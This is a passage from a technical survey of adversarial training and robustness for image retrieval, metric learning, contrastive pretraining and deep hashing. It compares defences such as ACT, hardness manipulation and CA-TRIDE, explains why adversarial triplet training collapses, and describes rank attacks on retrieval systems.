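### How much retrieval accuracy survives

Panum and colleagues trained with the second formulation, using an attack that takes one gradient step from a random start. They tested on classes absent from the training data, using five-step PGD to push each query away from its nearest correct match. The ℓ∞ budget was 0.01, which is about a third of the 8/255 that is standard for CIFAR-10 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The table gives Recall@1 in per cent.

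| Images | Loss | Ordinary, clean | Ordinary, attacked | Trained, clean | Trained, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB200) | Contrastive | 59.1 | 3.9 | 58.2 | 20.3 |
| Birds (CUB200) | Triplet | 59.3 | 4.0 | 53.4 | 16.9 |
| Cars (CARS196) | Contrastive | 74.0 | 1.4 | 72.1 | 35.7 |
| Cars (CARS196) | Triplet | 74.0 | 0.7 | 71.9 | 36.2 |
| Products (SOP) | Contrastive | 71.8 | 0.7 | 66.7 | 53.6 |
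| Products (SOP) | Triplet | 69.6 | 0.2 | 64.0 | 39.3 |

The best result is on SOP, where the adversarially trained contrastive model kept a Recall@1 of 53.6% under attack, against 71.8% for the undefended model on clean images. On the birds, the same method lowered clean accuracy by less than a point, but most queries still failed under attack. These figures probably overstate the model's robustness, because the attack had a small budget and only five steps. On website screenshots, the method reached a Recall@1 of 56.7% under attack, against 42.8% for VisualPhishNet, an earlier model for recognising fake websites. Panum and colleagues knew of no other previous attempt at a robust metric model.

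### Two views of an unlabelled image

Self-supervised contrastive training compares images without any class labels. In SimCLR, the standard method, the trainer makes two random views of each image by cropping it and changing its colours. The two views form a positive pair, and the other images in the batch serve as negatives. For a view with embedding $z_1$ and partner $z_2$, the loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(z_1,z_2)/\tau}}{\sum_{k\neq1}e^{\mathrm{sim}(z_1,z_k)/\tau}}$$

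where sim is the cosine similarity and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences. This is cross-entropy for the task of picking the partner out of the batch, so it has no flat region like the triplet loss. The attacker still has to choose between changing one view and changing both.

*Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Kim, Tack and Hwang, 2020) perturbs one view of an image so that the model confuses it with other images, then trains the model to place the perturbed view, its clean version and the image's other view close together. *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses CIFAR-10 to compare several choices of which views to perturb. After pretraining, it fine-tunes every model with labels and TRADES.

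| Pretraining | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9 | 49.4 |
| Both views clean | 81.6 | 50.0 |
| Both views perturbed | 78.7 | 50.1 |
| One view perturbed | 80.8 | 52.1 |
| One clean pair and one perturbed pair | 82.2 | 52.8 |

Perturbing both views lowered clean accuracy below that of a model with no pretraining and barely improved robustness over clean pretraining. Jiang and colleagues think that requiring the model to match two worst-case views is too strict and degrades the features. Combining a clean pair with a perturbed pair worked best, although it processes twice as many views per image. The differences in robust accuracy are small because adversarial fine-tuning provides most of the robustness.

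Batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals using their average and spread, works poorly when one loss mixes clean and perturbed images, because the two kinds have different statistics. Jiang and colleagues therefore gave each kind its own normalisation and shared all the other weights. When both kinds shared one normalisation, the clean accuracy of the model with one perturbed view fell from 80.8% to 75.2%, and its robust accuracy fell from 52.1% to 35.6%.

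They also froze a pretrained encoder and adversarially trained only a linear classifier on top of it. Robust accuracy was 44.2% with the normalisation for attacked images and 0.3% with the normalisation for clean images. The robustness therefore depends on a small part of the network, and deploying such a model with the normalisation for clean images removes nearly all of it.

Separate normalisation also helps when labels are available. In *Advancing Deep Metric Learning With Adversarial Robustness*, Singh, Kakizaki and Araki (2023) trained on images perturbed to move their embeddings towards that of another image. On the birds, clean Recall@1 was 62.8% after ordinary training, 61.7% after adversarial training with shared normalisation and 63.7% with separate normalisation. Under the same kind of attack, the three models scored 33.0%, 38.9% and 58.8%, respectively. This attack is targeted,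 so the figures are not comparable with those of Panum and colleagues.

The attacker can also change the original image, before any cropping or recolouring. *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?* (2021) does this and compares the perturbed original with two ordinary views. This matches the threat after deployment, when an attacker changes the image the user submits.

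Without labels, some negatives are false, meaning they belong to the same class as the image. With ten equally common classes, about a tenth are false. An attack that moves one dog image towards another doesn't harm later classification. *Adversarial Pretraining of Self-Supervised Deep Networks* (2022), a survey, describes work that identifies false negatives as one cause of these models' vulnerability and removes them from the loss.

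The loss can also compare more than two views. Ghofrani and Jamshidi (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff and Training Efficiency in Self-Supervised Learning*, took 16 crops of each image, perturbed each independently, and pulled every crop's embedding towards the average of all 16. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, this gave 76.6% clean and 28.5% robust accuracy after 530 minutes of training. SimCLR with two crops reached 72.9% and 16.8% after 934 minutes. A faster version of the 16-crop method, which reuses each gradient computation for both the attack and the weight update, reached 75.9% and 33.3% after 97 minutes. The 16-crop method and SimCLR also use different losses, so the number of crops may not account for the whole gain.

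### Binary codes for fast search

Large image collections often use deep hashing, which replaces each embedding with a short binary code. For a 32-bit code, the network produces 32 numbers and keeps only their signs. The distance between two codes is the Hamming distance, the number of bits that differ, which a computer can count very quickly. The sign function has a gradient of zero at every nonzero input, as *HashNet* (2017) explains, so neither the attacker nor the learner can use gradients through it.

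*Semantic-Aware Adversarial Training for Reliable Deep Hashing Retrieval* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) replaces the sign of an output f with tanh(αf), a smooth curve from −1 to 1. The attack starts with α = 0.1 and gradually raises it to 1. The low start matters because tanh is almost flat for large outputs. At f = 3, the slope is about 0.01 with α = 1 and about 0.09 with α = 0.1.

The attack also needs a target. Yuan and colleagues construct a "mainstay code" that is as close as possible to the codes of related images and as far as possible from those of unrelated ones:

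$$b_m=\mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i\,b_i^{(p)}-\sum_j w_j\,b_j^{(n)}\Big)$$

The $b^{(p)}$ are the codes of images that share a class with the query, the $b^{(n)}$ are the codes of the rest, and the weights $w$ correct for the different sizes of the two groups and for how many classes the images share. Hamming distance is a sum over bits, so choosing the best value for each bit separately gives the exact optimum. The mainstay code then serves as a label. The attacker moves one image's code away from the mainstay code, and the learner moves it back.

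Yuan and colleagues measured retrieval by mean average precision (MAP), which is higher when relevant images appear earlier in the results. On NUS-WIDE, a collection of web photographs, an undefended 32-bit model scored 77.5% on clean queries and 11.9% under attack with a budget of 8/255. After adversarial training, it scored 60.5% on clean queries and about 50% under attack. The 17-point drop on clean queries is large, though Yuan and colleagues call it slight. An earlier defence, which pulls an attacked image's code towards its clean code, scored 64.6% on clean queries but only 38.2% under the same attack.

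The attack's target also affects test results. *Reliable and Efficient Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Deep Hashing-Based Retrieval* (2023) attacked another adversarially trained 32-bit model, which had a clean score of 68.5% on NUS-WIDE. An older attack that only moves a query away from its own clean code lowered the score to 51.3%, while an attack guided by a representative code lowered it to 37.7%.

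### Perturbing the embedding instead of the image

An attacker who changes the embedding directly doesn't need PGD. Wang (2020), in *Person Re-Identification with Adversarial Triplet Embedding*, applies this to finding the same person in pictures from different cameras. Write a, p and n for the three embeddings and let the attacker move a by at most ε. With squared distances, the worst-case hardness is

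$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\big(\|a+\delta-p\|^2-\|a+\delta-n\|^2\big)=\|a-p\|^2-\|a-n\|^2+2\epsilon\|n-p\|$$

The worst move shifts the anchor in the direction from the positive to the negative. In the worked triplet, with the embeddings on a line, the squared hardness is 0.36 − 0.81 = −0.45. A move of 0.1 adds 2 × 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.3 and raises it to −0.15. The extra term acts as a margin that adapts to each triplet, much as the worst case in linear regression adds a penalty to the residual. Wang also replaces the hinge with a smooth function, so correctly ordered triplets still contribute a gradient.

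On CUHK03, a standard dataset for this task, the method raised the share of queries with the right person ranked first from 56.7% to 61.0%. Training on perturbed images lowered it to 54.7%. These results are all for clean images, and there is little reason to expect robustness to pixel changes, because Wang's network learns its embedding and nothing in the loss limits how far a small pixel change can move an image's embedding. The kernel method for regression could transfer protection from features to inputs because its features are fixed.

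### Why clustering is harder to defend

Most of the retrieval attacks above change only the query. A face-recognition system, for example, compares a new photograph with stored templates, which are embeddings that the operator computed in advance and the attacker cannot alter. Clustering has no templates and groups unlabelled images with nearby embeddings, so an attacker may be able to change both images in every comparison. If two pictures of the same person are 0.6 apart and a perturbation can move an embedding by 0.2, attacking one picture can increase the distance to 0.8, and attacking both can increase it to 1.0.

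*Towards Adversarially Robust Deep Metric Learning* proposes Ensemble Adversarial Training (EAT) for this setting. The method trains several models together:

1. Split the training data into as many parts as there are models, and give each model all the parts except one. The models then learn from different data and are less likely to make the same mistakes.
2. Perturb each image with PGD, using the sum of the gradients from all the models.
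3. Update each model on a weighted sum of its clean loss and its loss on these shared adversarial examples.
4. At test time, let the models vote on the label.

The loss compares each image with a learned representative vector for each class, so the attack can change one image at a time, as with mainstay codes. The models were trained with an attack budget of 16/255 and tested against ten-step PGD at 8/255. The table gives results on the bird images. Normalised mutual information (NMI) measures how well the clusters match the true classes, with 100% for a perfect match.

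| Training | R@1, clean | R@1, attacked | NMI, clean | NMI, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 53.3 | 7.2 | 60.0 | 31.0 |
| Standard adversarial training | 53.2 | 18.0 | 59.5 | 35.5 |
| Three separate models with voting | 53.5 | 17.9 | 59.0 | 34.8 |
| EAT without the data split | 54.5 | 21.5 | 59.3 | 36.1 |
| EAT | 52.8 | 24.0 | 56.9 | 38.0 |

Voting among separately trained models did not beat standard adversarial training, so EAT's gain comes from the shared attack and the data split. The gain is modest given that EAT requires training and running several models. It recovered only about a quarter of the NMI that the undefended model lost under attack.

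EAT takes a vote among its models instead of averaging their embeddings because an attacker can't differentiate through a vote. But non-differentiable steps are also a typical cause of gradient masking, so a convincing test has to ignore the vote and attack all the models' embeddings together. In EAT's favour, each of its models was also more robust on its own than the models from the other defences.

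The paper also argues that earlier defences are unsuitable for clustering because their training needs labelled templates. However, the methods of Panum and colleagues, like EAT, need only class labels for the training images.

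## Why does training on worst-case triplets collapse, and what prevents it?

Adversarial training on triplets often collapses when it uses the most damaging attack, which perturbs all three images. The network then gives nearly every image the same embedding, so retrieval is close to random. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Deep Ranking*, found this when they applied the standard min-max method to image retrieval, and Zhou and Patel (2022) also observed it in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness for Deep Metric Learning*.

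### Why a constant embedding lowers the loss

If all images have the same embedding, every distance is zero and the triplet loss is

$$\max(0,\ 0-0+m)=m$$

If every image gets the same embedding, the loss equals the margin m for every triplet, and an attacker cannot raise it as long as perturbed images get that embedding too. With a useful embedding, the loss can go much higher. Retrieval models usually scale every embedding to length 1, so two embeddings are at most 2 apart, the hardness lies between −2 and 2, and the loss can reach 2 + m. In the worked triplet of the previous section, where the margin was 0.2, an attack on all three images raised the loss from 0 to 0.7, and collapse would bring it down to 0.2.

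The gradient can also lead towards collapse. Suppose that all distances shrink by a factor s, from 1 towards 0. A triplet whose hardness under attack is H then has the loss

$$\max(0,\ sH+m)$$

Shrinking the distances between embeddings lowers the loss when H is positive and raises it when H is between −m and 0. So when the attacker leaves most triplets misordered, the network can reduce its loss just by drawing all the embeddings together. Features that the attack cannot change would reduce the loss further, but they are much harder to learn.

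Very hard triplets can also make ordinary training collapse, but less readily than adversarial training. Zhou and Patel measured the triplets that five standard selection methods choose at the start of training. Two methods gave an average hardness of about 0.04, already above zero, yet ordinary training on these triplets did not collapse. The network can reduce the hardness of clean triplets by learning, but an attacker who responds to the current weights raises it again at every step.

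Tian, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Collapse-Aware Triplet Decoupling for Adversarially Robust Image Retrieval*, tracked the average distance between embeddings and their separability as signs of collapse during training. Separability is d(a,n) − d(a,p) divided by the average distance, so uniform shrinkage does not affect it. Under standard adversarial training, the average distance fell drastically as the embeddings moved closer together, and separability became negative and fluctuated around zero as the classes became mixed up.

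Most experiments on collapse use the same setup. A ResNet-18, a fairly small image network pretrained for classification, learns 512-dimensional embeddings with a margin of 0.2. The training attack is PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and a step size of 1/255. The researchers report Recall@1 on clean images and the Empirical Robustness Score (ERS), an average of ten measurements under attack that ranges from 0 to 100 (higher is better).

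### Moving embeddings in any direction

The earliest of the main remedies, Embedding-Shifted Triplet (EST), replaces the attack on the loss with an attack on each image separately. It moves each image's embedding as far as possible from its clean position, in whatever direction is easiest, and then computes the ordinary triplet loss L on the three perturbed images:

$$L_{\text{EST}}=L(a+\delta_a,\ p+\delta_p,\ n+\delta_n),\qquad \delta_x=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} d(x+\delta,\,x)$$

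The reasoning behind EST is that every attack on a ranking has to move an embedding, so a model whose embeddings barely move should resist all of them. EST avoids collapse because its attack ignores which images belong together. The attack therefore makes some triplets harder and others easier, and the average hardness stays about the same.

This also makes EST inefficient. A triplet with distances of 0.8 to the positive and 0.7 to the negative is misordered and has a loss of 0.3. If the attack happens to move the positive 0.2 closer and the negative 0.2 farther away, the distances become 0.6 and 0.9 and the loss falls to zero, so the network learns nothing from a triplet it gets wrong.

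Other triplets give misleading gradients. The triplet loss pushes the negative directly away from the anchor. If the attack has moved the anchor past the negative, that direction can point towards the rest of the anchor's class. The update then mixes the two classes instead of separating them, and the wrong direction can change from one training step to the next.

On the CUB bird dataset, EST with 8 PGD steps lowered clean Recall@1 from 53.9% to 37.1% and raised the robustness score only from 3.8 to 7.9. With 32 steps, Recall@1 fell to 8.5% and the score to 5.3.

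Zhou and colleagues tested their explanation by fixing each fault separately. To reduce the misleading gradients, they left the anchor clean and perturbed only the positive and the negative. With 32 steps, this raised the robustness score from 5.3 to 26.6 on CUB and from 31.7 to 47.2 on the SOP product photographs, and slightly raised Recall@1. To waste fewer triplets, they increased the margin so that more triplets had a positive loss. On the Fashion-MNIST clothing images, increasing the margin from 0.2 to 0.8 raised the score from 36.4 to 63.9 but lowered Recall@1 from 78.6% to 77.1%. A margin of 1.0 was worse than 0.8 on both measures.

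They also trained on clean triplets with a penalty on how far an attacker can move each embedding, as in the third formulation of Panum and colleagues. On Fashion-MNIST, this nearly stopped the embeddings from moving and gave a score of 59.0, but Recall@1 fell to 71.2%.

### Pulling the positive and negative together

Anti-Collapse Triplet (ACT), which Zhou and colleagues proposed as a replacement for EST, gives the attack a definite direction. It leaves the anchor clean and perturbs the other two images so that their embeddings come as close together as possible:

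$$(\delta_p,\delta_n)=\arg\min_{\|\delta_p\|_\infty,\,\|\delta_n\|_\infty\le\epsilon} d(p+\delta_p,\ n+\delta_n),\qquad L_{\text{ACT}}=L(a,\ p+\delta_p,\ n+\delta_n)$$

The network then learns to separate the positive and negative embeddings again. If the two embeddings meet, they are equally far from the anchor, so the hardness is zero and the loss is m. The attack can make no further progress and stops. If they do not meet, the hardness is still at most the distance between them, by the triangle inequality.

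This stopping point matters because a collapsed model also has a loss of m. A successful ACT attack therefore leaves the loss no higher than it would be after collapse, so drawing all the embeddings together would not reduce the loss. ACT's gradients are also more useful than EST's because the update moves the positive towards a clean anchor and the negative away from it.

With 32 steps on CUB, ACT reached a Recall@1 of 27.5% and a robustness score of 33.9%, both far above EST. Its weakness is that the network learns little from the attack unless the attack brings the two embeddings close together. With only two steps, each pixel can change by at most 2/255, and the robustness score was 5.8%, barely above an undefended model's.

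### Raising hardness to a set target

Hardness manipulation, the method of Zhou and Patel, goes back to attacking all three images but stops the attack partway. Write H̃ for the hardness of the perturbed triplet and H* for a target. The attack solves

$$\min_{\delta_a,\delta_p,\delta_n}\ \max\big(0,\ H^*-\tilde H\big)^2$$

As long as H̃ is below the target, the direction that reduces this quantity is

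$$-\nabla_\delta\,(H^*-\tilde H)^2=2\,(H^*-\tilde H)\,\nabla_\delta\tilde H$$

The factor multiplying the gradient of H̃ is positive and PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so every step is the same as in an attack that maximises hardness directly. Once H̃ reaches the target, the gradient is zero and the attack stops. A triplet that is already harder than the target stays unchanged.

When H* equals the triplet's clean hardness, the attack does nothing and the method is ordinary training. Raising H* to 2, the highest possible hardness, gives full min-max training, because the attack never stops early. Between these limits, a target below zero keeps the attacked loss below m. The worked triplet has a clean hardness of −0.3. With a target of −0.1, the attack raises its loss from 0 to about 0.1, which gives the network something to learn while leaving the triplet in the right order.

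### Which targets cause collapse?

Zhou and Patel first took the target from another clean triplet with the same anchor. They used five ways of selecting triplets, listed here from the lowest average hardness at the start of training to the highest:

- Random selection takes any positive and any negative.
- Semihard selection takes a negative that is farther away than the positive, but by less than the margin, so the hardness is between −m and 0.
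- Softhard selection favours hard negatives and also hard positives.
- Distance selection chooses negatives with weights that depend on their distance.
- Hardest selection takes the closest negative in the batch.

They then trained a model on CUB for every combination of training triplet and target, using eight PGD steps. Each cell gives clean Recall@1 in per cent, followed by the robustness score. The diagonal cells show the results of ordinary training.

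| Target | Random triplets | Semihard triplets | Softhard triplets | Distance triplets | Hardest triplets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 53.9 / 3.8 | 43.9 / 5.4 | 48.3 / 13.7 | 52.7 / 4.8 | 51.0 / 4.7 |
| Semihard | 27.0 / 35.1 | 44.0 / 5.0 | 38.4 / 29.6 | 50.7 / 4.8 | 52.2 / 4.8 |
| Softhard | Collapse | Collapse | 55.7 / 6.2 | Collapse | Collapse |
| Distance | Collapse | Collapse | Collapse | 51.4 / 4.9 | 52.6 / 5.1 |
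| Hardest | Collapse | Collapse | Collapse | 54.7 / 5.4 | 48.9 / 5.0 |

Below the diagonal, the target is on average harder than the triplet, and eight of the ten models collapsed. One of the two that did not collapse, which pairs Distance triplets with a Hardest target, involves almost no attack because the two methods have nearly the same average hardness. Above the diagonal, most triplets are already harder than their targets and stay clean, so most of these models gained little robustness.

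Softhard selection behaves differently because the hardness of its triplets varies several times more than with the other methods. When it selects the targets, they are occasionally very hard, which was enough to cause a slow collapse even for triplets that were harder on average. When it selects the training triplets, many are easier than a Semihard target, so the attack can still make them harder.

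Only two combinations scored above 14, and both have a Semihard target. Zhou and Patel concluded that the target hardness should lie between −m and 0. This is consistent with the calculation for collapse, since at a hardness of zero the attacked loss equals the loss of a constant embedding.

### A target that rises as the loss falls

A target from another clean triplet becomes less useful as training goes on. The network pushes all clean triplets towards a hardness of −m, the target falls along with them, and the attack fades. A strong attack at the very start may also keep the network from learning a good embedding in the first place. Zhou and Patel therefore tied the target to the loss ℓ from the previous training step:

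$$H^*=-\min(m,\ \ell)$$

With a margin of 0.2, the target is −0.2 while the loss is 0.2 or more, −0.1 when the loss has fallen to 0.1, and near zero when the loss is near zero. If the attack becomes too strong and the loss rises, the target falls and the next attack is weaker.

These are the results on CUB with Softhard triplets and eight steps:

| Target | Clean Recall@1 (%) | Robustness score |
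|---|---|---|
| Hardness of a Semihard triplet | 38.4 | 29.6 |
| Fixed at −0.2 | 37.8 | 31.2 |
| Fixed at −0.1 | 36.8 | 33.8 |
| Fixed at 0 | 0.8 | 29.7 |
| Rising as the loss falls | 38.0 | 32.4 |

Compared with a well-chosen fixed target of −0.1, the rising target gained 1.2 points of Recall@1 but lost 1.4 points of robustness. The two probably performed similarly because the loss settled at about 0.1 during training, so the rising target also ended up near −0.1.

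The fixed target of 0 caused collapse, but ACT has the same stopping point and did not collapse. Zhou and Patel point out that ACT keeps the anchor clean and follows different gradients, which makes its attack harder to carry out in practice. The attack therefore often fails to reach zero, which may help protect ACT from collapse.

The collapsed model's robustness score of 29.7 is close to those of the working defences. An attack cannot move embeddings that are all in the same place, which raises several parts of the score. The score means little unless Recall@1 is reported alongside it.

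### The intra-class term

Hardness manipulation produces an attacked copy of each image in the triplet, and the ordinary loss uses these copies only to separate classes. Zhou and Patel add a term that also arranges images within a class. With ã for the attacked anchor, it is

$$L_{\text{ICS}}=\lambda\max\big(0,\ d(a,\tilde a)-d(a,p)\big)$$

The term is meant to resist attacks that only change the order of images within a class. It is zero when the anchor is closer to its own attacked copy than to another image of its class. ACT cannot use this term because ACT never attacks the anchor.

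On CUB, the term raised the robustness score from 32.4 to 33.5 and lowered Recall@1 from 38.0% to 37.2%. On Cars, the score rose more, from 42.4 to 47.9. But the term also brings the model closer to collapse. On CUB, an attack that pulls one image's embedding towards that of an unrelated image reached a cosine similarity of 0.81 with the term and 0.57 without it, where 1 means the two embeddings point in the same direction. On SOP, Zhou and Patel set the weight λ to 0.05 instead of 0.5, because the larger value lowered Recall@1 by about six points without improving the score.

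### Attacking the anchor and the candidates in turn

Stopping an attack at a fixed hardness can limit how far the embeddings move. Suppose the three embeddings lie on a line and the attack stops once the hardness has risen by 0.4. If only the anchor moves, it has to move by 0.2. If only the positive and the negative move, each has to move by 0.2. If all three move, 0.1 each is enough. An attack on all three images is the most damaging when each embedding can move by a fixed amount, but it moves each embedding the least when the hardness is fixed, so the network is trained only against small movements.

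CA-TRIDE, the method of Tian and colleagues, therefore alternates between two attacks. It perturbs the positives and negatives, which they call the candidates, in one batch and only the anchors in the next. Without a safeguard, these attacks are too strong. Recall@1 on CUB was 4.4% when training perturbed only candidates, 7.8% when it perturbed only anchors and 0.8% when it alternated.

The safeguard is a number called collapseness, which gives most weight to the shortest distances in a batch:

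$$C=d_w(A,P)-d_w(A,N),\qquad d_w(A,P)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,d(a_i,p_i)}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=e^{-\kappa\,(d(a_i,p_i)-d_{\min})}$$

Here $d_{\min}$ is the shortest anchor-positive distance in the batch, and κ sets how quickly the weights fall with distance. The formula for the negatives has the same form. With κ = 0, all weights are equal and C is the average hardness.

The weights make C signal collapse earlier than the average hardness does. Take a batch of three triplets with positives at distances of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 and negatives at 0.3, 0.9 and 1.0. The average hardness is 0.50 − 0.73 = −0.23, which looks safe. With κ = 10, the one close negative dominates, and C is 0.44 − 0.30 = 0.14, a sign of possible collapse because it is positive. The attack on the candidates raises C and stops once C reaches zero. When Tian and colleagues used the ordinary hardness instead of C to decide when to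 stop, the model collapsed.

The attack on the anchors has an extra term that moves each anchor towards its nearer negatives and away from its clean position. The learner has a matching extra loss on the nearest half of the positives and negatives. These additions account for much of the method's success:

| Version of CA-TRIDE on CUB | Clean Recall@1 (%) | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating, without the extra terms | 32.7 | 33.3 |
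| Alternating, with the extra attack term only | 34.6 | 38.4 |
| Full method | 34.9 | 38.6 |
| Candidates only | 33.8 | 37.9 |
| Anchors only | 34.2 | 34.0 |

All these versions use the collapseness rule and 16 PGD steps. With the same number of steps, the older method, hardness manipulation with the intra-class term, reached 35.5% and 36.0. Alternation and the collapseness rule alone did worse on both measures, and the extra attack term was needed to beat the older method. Alternating was only slightly better than attacking the candidates in every batch.

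### How much clean accuracy the defences cost

The next table lists each method's Recall@1, followed by its robustness score, on all three image collections. CA-TRIDE used 16 PGD steps in training and the other defences used 8.

| Training | CUB | Cars | SOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 53.9 / 3.8 | 62.5 / 3.6 | 62.9 / 4.0 |
| EST | 37.1 / 7.9 | 57.1 / 4.4 | 52.7 / 19.0 |
| ACT | 30.6 / 31.3 | 46.8 / 39.8 | 45.3 / 49.5 |
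| Hardness manipulation, rising target | 38.0 / 32.4 | 63.2 / 42.4 | 49.0 / 61.7 |
| The same with the intra-class term | 37.2 / 33.5 | 61.7 / 47.9 | 48.3 / 61.2 |
| CA-TRIDE | 34.9 / 38.6 | 60.7 / 47.7 | 48.3 / 62.4 |

Tian and colleagues give 58.9% for the undefended model on CUB, while earlier papers give 53.9%. Their other clean figures for this model match the earlier papers, so 53.9% is probably right.

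Both the drop in clean Recall@1 and the gain in robustness depend heavily on the dataset. Hardness manipulation with the intra-class term lost about 17 points of clean Recall@1 on CUB and 15 on SOP, but less than one on Cars. Under three attacks that directly target Recall@1, this model scored 13–26% on CUB, 31–48% on Cars, and 38–40% on SOP, while the undefended models scored 0–14%. The defended model kept about four fifths of its clean Recall@1 under each attack on SOP, and 35–71% on CUB, depending on the attack.

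Tian and colleagues compared CA-TRIDE with hardness manipulation at 32 steps and chose κ so that the two had similar clean accuracy. CA-TRIDE then had the higher score on every collection and took 470 minutes to train on CUB, compared with 550 for hardness manipulation. Its lead over the eight-step version in the table is less consistent, and on Cars that version was slightly better on both measures.

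More attack steps in training generally bring more robustness and less clean accuracy, but with diminishing returns:

| PGD steps in training, CUB | ACT | Hardness manipulation with the intra-class term |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46.5 / 5.8 | 45.2 / 15.2 |
| 4 | 38.4 / 13.9 | 41.8 / 24.6 |
| 8 | 30.6 / 31.3 | 37.2 / 33.5 |
| 16 | 28.6 / 34.7 | 35.5 / 36.0 |
| 32 | 27.5 / 33.9 | 34.9 / 36.0 |

Most of the improvement comes in the first eight steps, which is also the fewest that can use the whole budget at 1/255 per step.

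### How much of the advantage comes from sampling

In these comparisons, ACT trained on Random triplets and hardness manipulation on Softhard ones. Zhou and Patel acknowledge that the high Recall@1 of their method comes largely from this choice. Their own results on CUB, with eight steps and without the intra-class term, separate the two effects:

| Training | Random triplets | Softhard triplets |
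|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 53.9 / 3.8 | 55.7 / 6.2 |
| ACT | 30.6 / 31.3 | 42.8 / 18.7 |
| Hardness manipulation, rising target | 24.8 / 37.3 | 38.0 / 32.4 |

Softhard triplets raised Recall@1 by 12 to 13 points for both defences. With the same triplets, ACT had the higher clean accuracy in both columns, so hardness manipulation's clean advantage in the main comparison comes entirely from sampling. Its real advantage is that it loses less robustness when the triplets change. Moving from Random to Softhard triplets lowered its robustness by 5 points and ACT's by almost 13. Even with 32 steps, ACT on Softhard triplets reached a score of only 24.2, with a Recall@1 of 39.4%.

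The choice of triplets also complicates the result on Cars, where the defended model performs about as well on clean data as the undefended one. The undefended model was trained on Random triplets, which are worse than those the defended model used, so robustness probably reduces clean performance by more than this comparison shows.

A simpler way to protect clean accuracy would be to add the ordinary triplet loss on clean images. When Zhou and Patel tried this with ACT and with their own method, Recall@1 improved but robustness fell drastically. A similar mixture worked well in the contrastive experiments of Jiang and colleagues when clean and perturbed images were normalised separately.

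### Comparing with something the attacker cannot move

The defences above limit how hard the attacker can make a triplet. Another way to avoid collapse is to compare the attacked image with a reference that the attacker cannot change.

*Towards Adversarially Robust Deep Metric Learning* does this with the proxies it uses for EAT, which are learned class vectors that the attacker cannot move. The paper warns that classifier defences may converge poorly when adapted to embeddings, because the targets change along with the weights. Standard adversarial training with proxies nevertheless produced a model that had not collapsed. It clearly separated the classes on clean CUB images, although it performed poorly under attack. Zhou and Patel had left open whether other losses would avoid collapse, and this result suggests that some do.

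A more recent method uses the original model as the reference. Kira, Rasheed and Mazzara (2026), in *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models*, fine-tune models that recognise where a photograph was taken by finding similar photographs with known locations. The attacker changes only the query. Besides a ranking loss, the training objective contains an embedding-distance penalty

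$$\lambda\,\|f_\theta(x')-f_0(x)\|_2^2$$

where x is the clean query, x′ is the attacked one, $f_\theta$ is the model in training and $f_0$ is a frozen copy of the original.

This penalty discourages collapse. Suppose the new model gives every image the same embedding c, of length 1. If μ is the average of the original embeddings, the average squared distance between the new and original embeddings is 2 − 2c·μ. When the original embeddings point in many different directions, μ is close to zero and this distance is close to 2, half of the largest possible value. The triplet loss has no such penalty, because it depends only on distances between the new model's embeddings.

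Kira and colleagues also introduce the attack gradually. The first epoch has no attack, and the budget then grows from a tenth of its full size to all of it over five epochs. This resembles the rising target of Zhou and Patel, but the increase follows a fixed schedule instead of depending on the loss. As a further safeguard, they compare the ten nearest neighbours of 256 fixed images under the new and the original model, and stop training if the average overlap falls below 15%.

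On one of the two models, clean Recall@1 had fallen by 2.2 points after three epochs of adversarial training with the penalty, and by 9.5 points without it. The two versions used different ranking losses, so the penalty may not explain the whole difference. The penalty also requires an original model that is already good at retrieval. The ResNet-18 experiments started from a network trained for classification, whose embeddings would have been a poorer reference.

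## How is robustness measured when there is no class to get wrong?

A classifier under attack either predicts the correct label or doesn't, so a single percentage can describe its robustness. A retrieval model returns an ordered list, and one attacker may want to move a particular item up or down that list while another may only want to make the first result wrong. A model can resist one of these attacks and fail against the other.

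### What attackers want from a ranking

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the goals with an online shop that finds products by photograph. In a candidate attack, a dishonest seller can alter a product's stored photo to raise its rank in customers' results, or to lower it if the product is a competitor's. In a query attack, someone who intercepts the customer's own photo can alter it to promote or demote chosen products.

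Cruder attacks on the query aim to move its embedding towards that of an unrelated image, or as far as possible from its original position in any direction. Others aim to make the nearest image a wrong match, or to push the original top result out of the first few places.

A query attack disturbs the whole list of results, so users may notice it. A customer who searches with a picture of a lamp, for example, may see shelves and toasters. Zhou and colleagues therefore tested a version with a penalty that keeps the original top five results near the top. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the attack without the penalty raised a random item from the middle of the list to the top 3.7%, while the version with the penalty raised it only to the top 29.2%.

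### Turning a rank into a loss

An item's rank is one plus the number of items closer to the query:

$$\mathrm{Rank}(q,c)=1+\sum_{x\in X}\mathbf{1}\big[d(q,x)<d(q,c)\big]$$

Here q is the query, c is the chosen item, X is the collection, and the bracket counts 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. A small change to c usually leaves every count as it was, so PGD has no gradient to follow. Zhou and colleagues replace each count with a term that shrinks gradually. To raise c in the results of every query in a set Q, the attacker solves

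$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \sum_{q\in Q}\sum_{x\in X}\max\big(0,\ d(q,c+\delta)-d(q,x)\big)$$

Each term is a triplet loss with a margin of zero, in which the query is the anchor, c is the positive and x is the negative. The term is above zero while x ranks ahead of c, and zero once c ranks ahead of x. To lower an item's rank, the attacker swaps the two distances.

Suppose that item c is at distance 0.9 from a single query and four other items are at 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 1.2. Then c ranks fourth, and the gaps between it and the three closer items sum to 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.7. Moving c to 0.75 puts it third and reduces the sum to 0.3. At 0.45 it ranks first and the sum is zero.

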